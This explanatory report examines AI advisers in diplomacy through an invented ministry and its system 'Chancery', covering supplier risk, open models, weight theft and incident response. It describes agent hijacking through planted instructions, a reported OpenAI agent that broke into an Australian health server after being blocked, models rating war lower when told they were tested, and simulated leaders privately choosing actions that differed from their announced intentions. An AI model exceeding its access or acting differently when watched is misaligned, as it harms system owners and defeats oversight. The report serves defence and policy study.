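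Washington lifted the ban later that month, but the argument continued into July. The Jerusalem Post published a Reuters account of the dispute as *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech*. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, saw the ban as proof that Washington had a "kill-switch" for essential technologies and was willing to use it. Another member, Aura Salla, warned Europe against building on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government".

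The US replied on 16 July in a cable from Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, to American diplomats around the world. Rubio told them to argue that "there is no government 'magic button'" and that pausing narrow uses of a powerful technology, or testing it for 30 days before release, does not amount to a kill switch. On 2 June President Trump had asked companies to voluntarily submit new models for such testing. Rubio also told diplomats to promote American AI as the best available and to describe building rival systems from scratch as a waste of time and resources. The cable didn't mention Anthropic or the ban.

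Washington sent a letter, and the company turned off its own service. This took no hidden button. Rubio may well be right that none exists, and nothing in the public record suggests one. The order is hard to call narrow, because it covered every foreign national, which under American law includes nearly everyone in Arden's foreign ministry. But it named only two models from one company and lasted less than three weeks. A ministry with a tested alternative might have lost a few days' work, while one without could have lost its adviser in the last week of the cod talks.

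Customers of Chinese companies face a similar risk. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* describes signs that Beijing may restrict exports of Chinese AI, including open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, adds that new licences for Chinese models already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Either government could cut off Arden's access to newer models, although neither could delete a model Arden has already downloaded.

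### What an open model costs

Running an open-weight model in-house gives the ministry control over its queries and updates, but usually means accepting a weaker model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models.

The size of the gap depended on the task. On a test of advanced science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. In DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI's estimate is probably the better guide because it included tests that developers could not have seen. Neither set of tests covered diplomacy, however, so a model eight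 months behind at programming might still draft a fisheries clause as well as the leading models.

In some fields the gap may have narrowed since. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview did five months earlier.

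The ministry also needs hardware. CAISI used a cloud service to run V4 Pro on some of Nvidia's most powerful chips. If Arden rented the same chips from a foreign cloud company, that company could again read the queries, and Arden would lose the main benefit of choosing an open model. A smaller model would fit on cheaper machines in the ministry's basement, but its quality would be even lower. Arden would also need staff, which a large supplier already has, to install security updates and watch for intruders at night.

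### Apertus and publicly built models

Bruce Schneier expects governments to use their own AI for sensitive negotiations. At the Harvard panel, he named Apertus, from Switzerland's national computing centre, as the pioneer. According to the Harvard Gazette, he said a government AI would not send a user's data to an unknown company and would be designed around principles other than profit.

The computing centre built Apertus with two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. Most open-weight models come with only the weights, so their users know little about what they were trained on. With Apertus, Arden could search the training text for Belmark's false catch figures, or for repeated strings that might indicate a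 backdoor. The search would be huge and could miss a well-disguised document, but a ministry can't attempt it at all with a typical commercial model.

The developers also left out websites that had asked AI companies not to collect their text. This probably excluded more good journalism than propaganda, so Arden would need to supply reliable news through Chancery's searches.

Public ownership alone doesn't keep queries private. If Arden used Apertus through a company's website, that company could read everything, whereas a copy on the ministry's machines would send nothing to Switzerland. Because the model is open, Belmark can also download it and practise against it. The 2025 version was about as capable as other open models of its size and well behind the best commercial ones. A public institution would need far more money to close that gap and to keep it closed as companies release new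 models every few months.

Apertus might therefore suit work where secrecy matters more than capability, such as summarising cables. Arden could reserve a stronger commercial model for tasks that involve only public documents.

### Official tests of resistance to hijacking

A weaker model may also be easier to attack. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It gave agents ordinary tasks and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American frontier models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' passwords.

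TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran the models from their weights rather than through the companies' services. The weakness is therefore in the model and would remain if a ministry ran it on its own machines. Private hosting protects Arden from a prying supplier, but it doesn't protect the model from instructions hidden in Belmark's note.

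The newest official result is more favourable to Chinese developers. In 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 from Zhipu (now Z.ai), probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The model appeared "potentially more robust" against hijacking than the other Chinese open models CAISI had tested. That comparison leaves out American models, so it doesn't show how much of the 12-fold gap remains. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how well another Chinese model could attack computers, not how easily someone could hijack it.

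How much the 12-fold difference matters also depends on the baseline success rate. If a single attack succeeded 1% of the time against one model (an illustrative rate) and 12% against another, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have about a 10% chance of at least one success against the first and about 72% against the second. If the rates were 0.01% and 0.12%, other safeguards would matter much more than the choice of model.

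CAISI, which ran the tests, has an interest in the result. It is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and the Trump administration had directed it to evaluate Chinese models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the 2025 results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but that warning would also apply to the many countries for which American AI is foreign.

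The figures are still worth taking seriously. Anyone can download the DeepSeek weights and repeat the tests. CAISI chose its tests of V4 Pro before it saw the results, and it published findings unfavorable to American companies, including that V4 Pro cost less than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven tests. Given these figures, Arden should run its own hijacking tests on every candidate, using documents like those Chancery reads.

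American models can also be hijacked. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others. More capable models were not always more secure.

A model's tendency to repeat government narratives matters to a diplomat, as does its resistance to hijacking. In the 2025 comparison, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. CAISI did not report an equivalent test for American government narratives, which Arden might want if it were negotiating with Washington.

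### Protecting the weights from theft

Whoever hosts the model must also stop thieves from copying it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees. It also defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, graded roughly by the scale of their operations.

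| Level | Attackers it should stop | Scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
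| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The lower levels are mostly good ordinary security. For the higher ones, RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights in a few closely monitored places, letting fewer people access them, and using confidential computing. Level 5 would also require completely isolated networks and hardware that lets people use a model without being able to extract it. RAND expected some of this to take years to develop.

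Leading companies have aimed lower. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers, which corresponds roughly to Level 3. It may have gone further since. But a foreign ministry's most important opponents are at Levels 4 and 5, and a ministry that hosts its own model must stop them without a large AI company's security team. The October 2026 attack on the European Commission, reportedly carried out with a free hacking tool, suggests this will be difficult.

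How much protection Arden needs depends on what the theft would be worth. Suppose, for illustration, that a tonne of cod quota is worth €3,000 a year. The 8,000 tonnes that Arden could lose if Belmark learned its limit would then be worth €24 million a year, so even an operation that cost $10 million could pay for itself within months. But Belmark would be foolish to spend that money on the weights if it could steal the position paper from the library instead, so the library needs at least as much protection as the model.

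With an open-weight model, only Arden's additions are worth stealing, and they may be easy to steal. Suppose, again for illustration, that the full model takes up 200 gigabytes and the ministry's network limits Chancery's server to sending out 100 megabytes a day, which is plenty for text. Copying the full model through that connection would take about five and a half years. But developers often tune a model by training a small add-on file and leaving the original weights unchanged. If Arden's add-on were 200 megabytes, a thief who already had the public model could copy the rest in two days. Arden should therefore encrypt the add-on and restrict who can open it, as well as limiting outgoing data.

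### Sharing one supplier or using several

Allies often buy the same technology because it is good and helps them work together. Sharing a supplier doesn't necessarily make any one of them less safe, but it means their systems may all fail at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If Arden and two allies use separate suppliers whose failures are independent, the chance that all three lose their systems in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0008%. If they share a supplier, it is 2%. The average number of system failures is the same in both cases, but when a shared supplier fails, the allies can't help one another.

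Sharing probably raises the 2% as well, because an attacker who can reach three ministries through one company has more reason to try. An accident or political decision that affects a shared supplier can also disrupt many customers at once, as Anthropic's customers found in June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries, including among companies not involved in the dispute.

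A less noticeable failure may be worse for diplomacy. If the three allies asked the same model whether Belmark was bluffing, and the model had a blind spot, all three would get the same bad advice. Their officials might then compare notes and mistake the agreement for confirmation.

Pozniak and Sania point out that secrecy makes it hard to tell how many states rely on the same few models, and that shared data systems make it hard to leave a supplier. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that developers can adapt and rename an open model without disclosing its origin, so two competing products may be built on the same model. Arden should ask each supplier in writing which model its product uses.

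Even unrelated models share some weaknesses. When CAISI and its partners tried the contest's successful attacks on other models, some worked across many models and tasks. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. If Arden's backup is weaker than its main model, an attack that works on the main model will probably work on the backup too.

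Using several suppliers makes it less likely that Arden will be left without a system, but each supplier is another place from which its secrets can leak or be stolen. If three suppliers all held Arden's position papers and each had a 2% chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak a year would be about 5.9% (1 − 0.98³), nearly three times the risk with one supplier.

Arden can get most of the benefit without that drawback by giving its suppliers different work. A foreign commercial model could analyse published fisheries research, and an open-weight model on the ministry's machines could handle the cables. The in-house model could also take over the fisheries work if the foreign service became unavailable, provided that Arden's staff had practised the switch and kept the software up to date. A backup left unpatched for a year might be the easiest way for an attacker to get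 into the ministry's systems.

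## Detecting an attack and responding without escalating a crisis

Some attacks on Chancery will get past every safeguard. Arden then has to notice that someone is manipulating the system and respond without turning a computer incident into a confrontation with Belmark.

### Signs of manipulation

A former CIA official who led the agency's digital transformation writes in The Cipher Brief that a compromised AI keeps working normally in most circumstances, which hides the compromise from ordinary security monitoring. Staff therefore have to monitor Chancery's recommendations and requests.

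| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Advice changes for no clear reason | Random variation, or a supplier's update | Ask the old question again, many times |
| A concession repeats Belmark's wording | Belmark's draft was the clearest text available | Find where the phrase entered Chancery's records |
| Chancery requests files its task doesn't need | Poor planning by the model | Compare the request with those for similar tasks |
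| An independent system, or the desk officer who follows Belmark, disagrees | Either may be wrong | Compare the evidence behind each view |

A change in a model's advice is weaker evidence of an attack than it seems. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 9,514 questions about nuclear policy to eight models, five times each. On questions about how far to escalate a crisis, the models gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Nobody had attacked these models, but the researchers shuffled the options and used a setting that lets answers vary, so a system set up for consistency should vary less.

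Arden should therefore compare batches of answers. Suppose, for illustration, that Chancery normally recommends retaliation in 10% of runs on a standard test question. One such answer means little, but six or more in ten runs would happen by chance only about once in 7,000 batches. A batch like that means something has changed, though the change may only be in the supplier's software.

Small manipulations are much harder to find. Suppose Chancery's recommended quotas typically miss the best figure by about 2,000 tonnes in either direction, and an attacker lowers them all by 500. The typical error in an average of *n* recommendations is 2,000 ÷ √*n*, so Arden would need about 64 recommendations to reduce that error to 250 tonnes and see the shift with any confidence, and the cod talks might produce only a dozen. A regrettable concession is also weak evidence of an attack, because human negotiators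 make them too and Chancery will have given a plausible reason for each of its own.

### Logs and planted secrets

Investigators need records complete enough to replay any decision. Arden should log:

- all the text the model received, including its instructions and a digital fingerprint of each document
- the model's version and settings
- everything it wrote, including tool requests that other software refused
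- who approved each action, and what they changed
- every change to its accounts and permissions.

The logs should be kept on a separate machine, where Chancery's accounts can add entries but not edit them. Investigators can then rerun an old question with one document removed. If the advice to retaliate disappears, they know to check that document. It may still be accurate, because removing a true report of an attack would change the advice too.

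The replay must not reveal that it is a test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence that said this was a test of alignment with human values lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's rating fell. If investigators told Chancery that it was under suspicion, it might give unusually calm advice, and they might wrongly clear it.

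A planted false secret can reveal a leak that the logs miss. Arden could file a decoy position paper that gives its limit as 34,700 tonnes, and set an alarm to go off when anyone opens it. Each copy could contain a slightly different number, so that an offer of exactly 34,700 would point to one particular library or backup. The false limit should be higher than the real one of 30,000, because a thief who believed it would then offer Arden more. But Belmark might abandon the talks if it can't offer 34,700 tonnes, and Arden's own staff might believe the paper unless a few trusted officials keep a list of decoys. A false password is safer, since nobody has an honest reason to use it.

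### The order of the response

1. **Suspend the system's authority.** The duty officer cancels Chancery's passwords and blocks its mail and payments in the systems that carry them out, rather than just telling the model to stop.
2. **Preserve evidence.** Technicians copy the logs, the model, its documents and the contents of the computer's memory before anyone restarts or updates it. Switching the machine off first would erase the memory.
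3. **Return to human channels.** Diplomats take over the correspondence, using phone numbers kept on paper and a separate email service, in case the attacker is reading the usual one.
4. **Review past advice.** Officials work back to the last date on which they have good reason to think the system was sound. They start with decisions that Arden can still reverse.
5. **Correct messages already sent.** A named diplomat tells each recipient which message to disregard, without guessing aloud at who was responsible.
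6. **Decide whom to tell.** The minister and the national cyber agency come first, then the supplier and any allies that use the same model. Belmark and the public may need to know as well.

If a message could start a fight, the correction has to go out before step five. Arden's intelligence officers may object to the first step, because the attacker would learn from it that Arden has noticed. They could leave Chancery running as bait, but only if it can no longer take any action and everyone who reads its advice knows to ignore it.

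### One morning of forged reports

Suppose that the final round of cod talks begins tomorrow. (Every detail here is invented.)

| Time | What happens | What Arden does |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40 | Three websites and an email report that a Belmark patrol boat rammed an Arden trawler and killed two of its crew | Chancery adds the reports to its morning briefing |
| 06:10 | Chancery recommends seizing four Belmark trawlers in Arden's main port, and drafts a warning to Belmark | A tired diplomat approves the warning and sends the recommendation to the minister |
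| 06:40 | The desk officer sees that the warning repeats a phrase from the email, and that the coastguard has issued no alert | The duty director blocks Chancery's accounts and phones the coastguard |
| 07:15 | The coastguard has received no distress call, but can't reach the trawler | The minister delays any seizure until 10:00 and sends a rescue ship; technicians copy the logs |
| 07:30 | Belmark reads the warning and puts two patrol boats on alert | Arden's ambassador phones to withdraw the warning, and says that Arden is checking reports of a collision |
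| 09:00 | The trawler answers by radio, with its crew safe | The ambassador tells Belmark, which ends the alert |
| 11:00 | In replays, Chancery recommends seizure nine times in ten with the reports, and once in ten without them | Officials review the week's advice and alert two allies that use the same supplier |
| 16:00 | Technicians trace all four reports to accounts created the day before, on servers rented in a third country | Ministers announce the forgery without naming a culprit |

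Until 09:00, nobody in Arden knew whether the reports were true. The minister could safely delay the retaliatory seizure, because it would have served Arden about as well at 10:00 as at 07:00. The rescue could not wait, so the ship left at once. Chancery's briefing had presented the two as equally urgent.

### Why attribution is hard

Attribution means finding out who was responsible for an attack. Arden would have to identify the computers the forger used, the people who operated them and whoever gave the order. Identifying the rented servers establishes only the first of these. Their owner may not know the customer's real name, and a court in the third country could take months to order a search.

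Attackers also plant misleading clues. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code meant to implicate North Korean hackers. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A forged report gives investigators even less to examine than malware does, and a language model can remove the grammatical mistakes that might once have revealed a foreign author.

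Motive doesn't identify the attacker either. Belmark would gain if Arden looked reckless on the eve of the talks, but so would a third fishing nation that wanted them to fail, and Belmark's own boats came close to a clash. A friendly intelligence service might know who was responsible but refuse to publish its evidence, leaving Arden unable to convince anyone else. Arden needs to identify the attacker only if it wants to retaliate. It can correct its messages, warn its allies and block the false sites without naming anyone.

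### The intrusion that no state ordered

In at least one case, investigators who suspected a hostile government of an intrusion would have been wrong. On 23 September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health system. CNN's *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been running an internal evaluation in which its models looked up statistics about Australia.

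The agent's task was to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried to get non-public data from another health agency and failed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

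The warning took a long time to reach anyone in charge.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the system |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
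| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator have learned of it |

OpenAI could reconstruct the event in August only because it still had records from June. A ministry that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no logs from June to review.

The Australian prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds that the government had designed and tested its procedures well for malicious attacks, but not for a novel incident like the one reviewed. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early. The review recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents, with deadlines.

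After an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal, the country's defence minister called the effect "relatively minor", and an OpenAI executive later apologised to members of parliament, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The two sides could settle the matter calmly partly because they wanted to work together. The political scientist Michael Horowitz makes a similar point in Hall's *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*. If the same agent had entered a Chinese ministry's server during a dispute over Taiwan, Beijing would have had little reason to accept that an American company's software had done it by accident.

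Chancery could cause such an incident itself. If a diplomat asked for figures on Belmark's cod landings and the official website blocked the request, a capable agent might look for another way in. Chancery's logs would then be Arden's best evidence that nobody had ordered a break-in. Arden also needs an address for security warnings and someone to read them at night and at weekends.

### Misreading in the grey zone

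An intruder who can read a coastguard's patrol schedule can often delete it too. If Belmark finds Arden's spies on its coastguard's server, it can't tell from their access whether they want information for the talks or plan to disable its patrols. It may assume they plan to disable them and send its boats out while it still can. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warn that deep mistrust between major powers makes it easy to mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

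When a government acts on a manipulated AI's advice, the victim sees a real government action and takes it for policy. *Automatic Diplomatic* imagines Russia following an AI's advice to sabotage Poland's internet infrastructure in retaliation for Poland sending tanks to Ukraine. Poland's allies would have no precedent to guide them and would struggle to deter Russia without provoking more sabotage. If someone else had manipulated the AI, a response aimed at Russian policy would also have the wrong target.

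Russia could say its system had been hacked, but so could any government that wanted to test its neighbour and avoid the blame. A correction is easier to believe when the government making it also gives something up. Arden's claim that it never meant to threaten Belmark would be more convincing if Arden made it within the hour and kept its own patrol boats in port.

### What crisis simulations show

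In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of simulated crises and found that all five tended to escalate at first, with rare jumps to violent or nuclear action. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from 2025 for 12 newer models.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer and more detailed simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn:

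1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move.
2. It announced an intention, then privately chose an action, which could be different. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.
3. The game revealed both sides' actions at the same moment.
4. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, which made them one to three steps more severe. Only the side that acted learned that this was an accident.

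Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use against military forces, appeared in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level moves, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

The accidents resemble the actions of a manipulated diplomatic AI because the opponent sees what happened but not whether anyone intended it. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. The models sometimes exploited their own accidents, for example by treating one as cover for a later, deliberate nuclear threat.

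GPT-5.2 escalated much further when it faced a deadline. Its typical peak rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out war. It lost all four of its games against the other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. An attacker might therefore do more damage by forging an ultimatum with a deadline than by forging an insult.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and that newer models may behave differently. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. The rules also gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and a side with enough territory won the game. Conceding therefore usually meant losing territory, which makes the models' refusal to concede less surprising.

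Attackers may not need false facts. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that presenting a dispute over Greenland in terms of coercion raised the rate of escalation across eight models from 10.7% to 28.6%. In the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. These additions significantly raised the share of nuclear choices for three of the eight models, by about four to eight percentage points. The country being advised had a larger effect. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States.

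These percentages are poor estimates of what a real government would do. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and Payne's models had no cabinet or general to overrule them. Chupilkin's result is another reason for doubt, because a model that recognises a simulation as a test may answer differently in a real crisis. The studies are better evidence that wording, deadlines and accidents can substantially change a model's advice, which would be useful for an attacker to know.

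### What international law offers

The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations gives an embassy's secrets strong protection on paper. Article 24 makes a mission's archives and documents inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be". Article 27 requires the host country to protect the mission's free communication and makes its official correspondence inviolable.

If Belmark intercepted email between Arden's embassy in Belmark and the ministry at home, it would struggle to defend this under Article 27. The position paper in the ministry's own library has weaker legal protection, because it belongs to the ministry rather than to a mission abroad. Courts can read the protection narrowly. In 2018 Britain's Supreme Court admitted a leaked American cable as evidence, partly because nobody had shown that the leaked copy came from the London embassy's archive.

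In 2015, a United Nations group of government experts also agreed 11 norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on states to follow them. Under the norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, or intentionally damage critical infrastructure. After an incident, they should consider the wider context and the difficulty of attribution, which is sensible advice for a minister deciding how to respond. But the norms are voluntary, and none of them forbids spying.

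International law has no general ban on espionage, and most governments that might propose one also spy. In 2013, Timor-Leste asked arbitrators to invalidate an oil and gas treaty because Australia had allegedly bugged Timorese cabinet offices during the negotiations. Timor-Leste dropped the case in 2017 as the two countries negotiated a new sea boundary, so no tribunal ruled on the bugging.

Manipulation gives Arden a better argument than theft does. Under Article 49 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can invoke fraud to escape a treaty if another negotiating state's fraud led it to agree. Feeding Chancery forged catch figures might qualify. But states have hardly ever used the article, and Arden would have to prove that Belmark was behind the forgery and that the forgery affected the decision. Good logs could help prove the effect on the decision.

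### Authenticated messages and hotlines

A digital signature lets Belmark check that a message came from the holder of Arden's secret key and that nobody has altered it since. This would stop an outsider from forging a threat in Arden's name, but it would not have helped at 06:10, because the warning came from Arden's own ministry. A signature would have made it more convincing. A person should hold the key for any message about force, on a device that Chancery can't reach. The two ministries could also agree to ignore such messages until a known official confirms them by phone.

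Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. A hotline for AI incidents should not depend on the networks that might be under attack. Both sides must also be willing to use it, and in February 2023 China's defense ministry declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

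The United States and China have agreed to try such a channel. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which it calls "super intelligence", and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy write in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Both accounts can be true, because two governments can announce the same plan without signing a binding text.

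The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the dialogue had begun. That doesn't show that the incident channel works yet. The September announcements did not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. A narrow definition might exclude a case like Australia's, while a broad one could fill the channel with routine hacking complaints.

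Mistrust is another obstacle. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for the two countries to cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management, despite their rivalry and American accusations of AI theft. A government that reports an incident reveals a weakness in its own systems, so each side has a reason to wait for the other to report first.

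The choice of officials matters too. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch at the US-China talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action.

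As a more modest start, Arden and Belmark could each name a duty officer with the authority to withdraw a message, pair that officer with a technician who can read the logs, and test the line every month. They should also agree in advance that reporting a malfunction is not an admission of fault, so that neither side waits for legal advice before calling while the other's patrol boats are leaving port.
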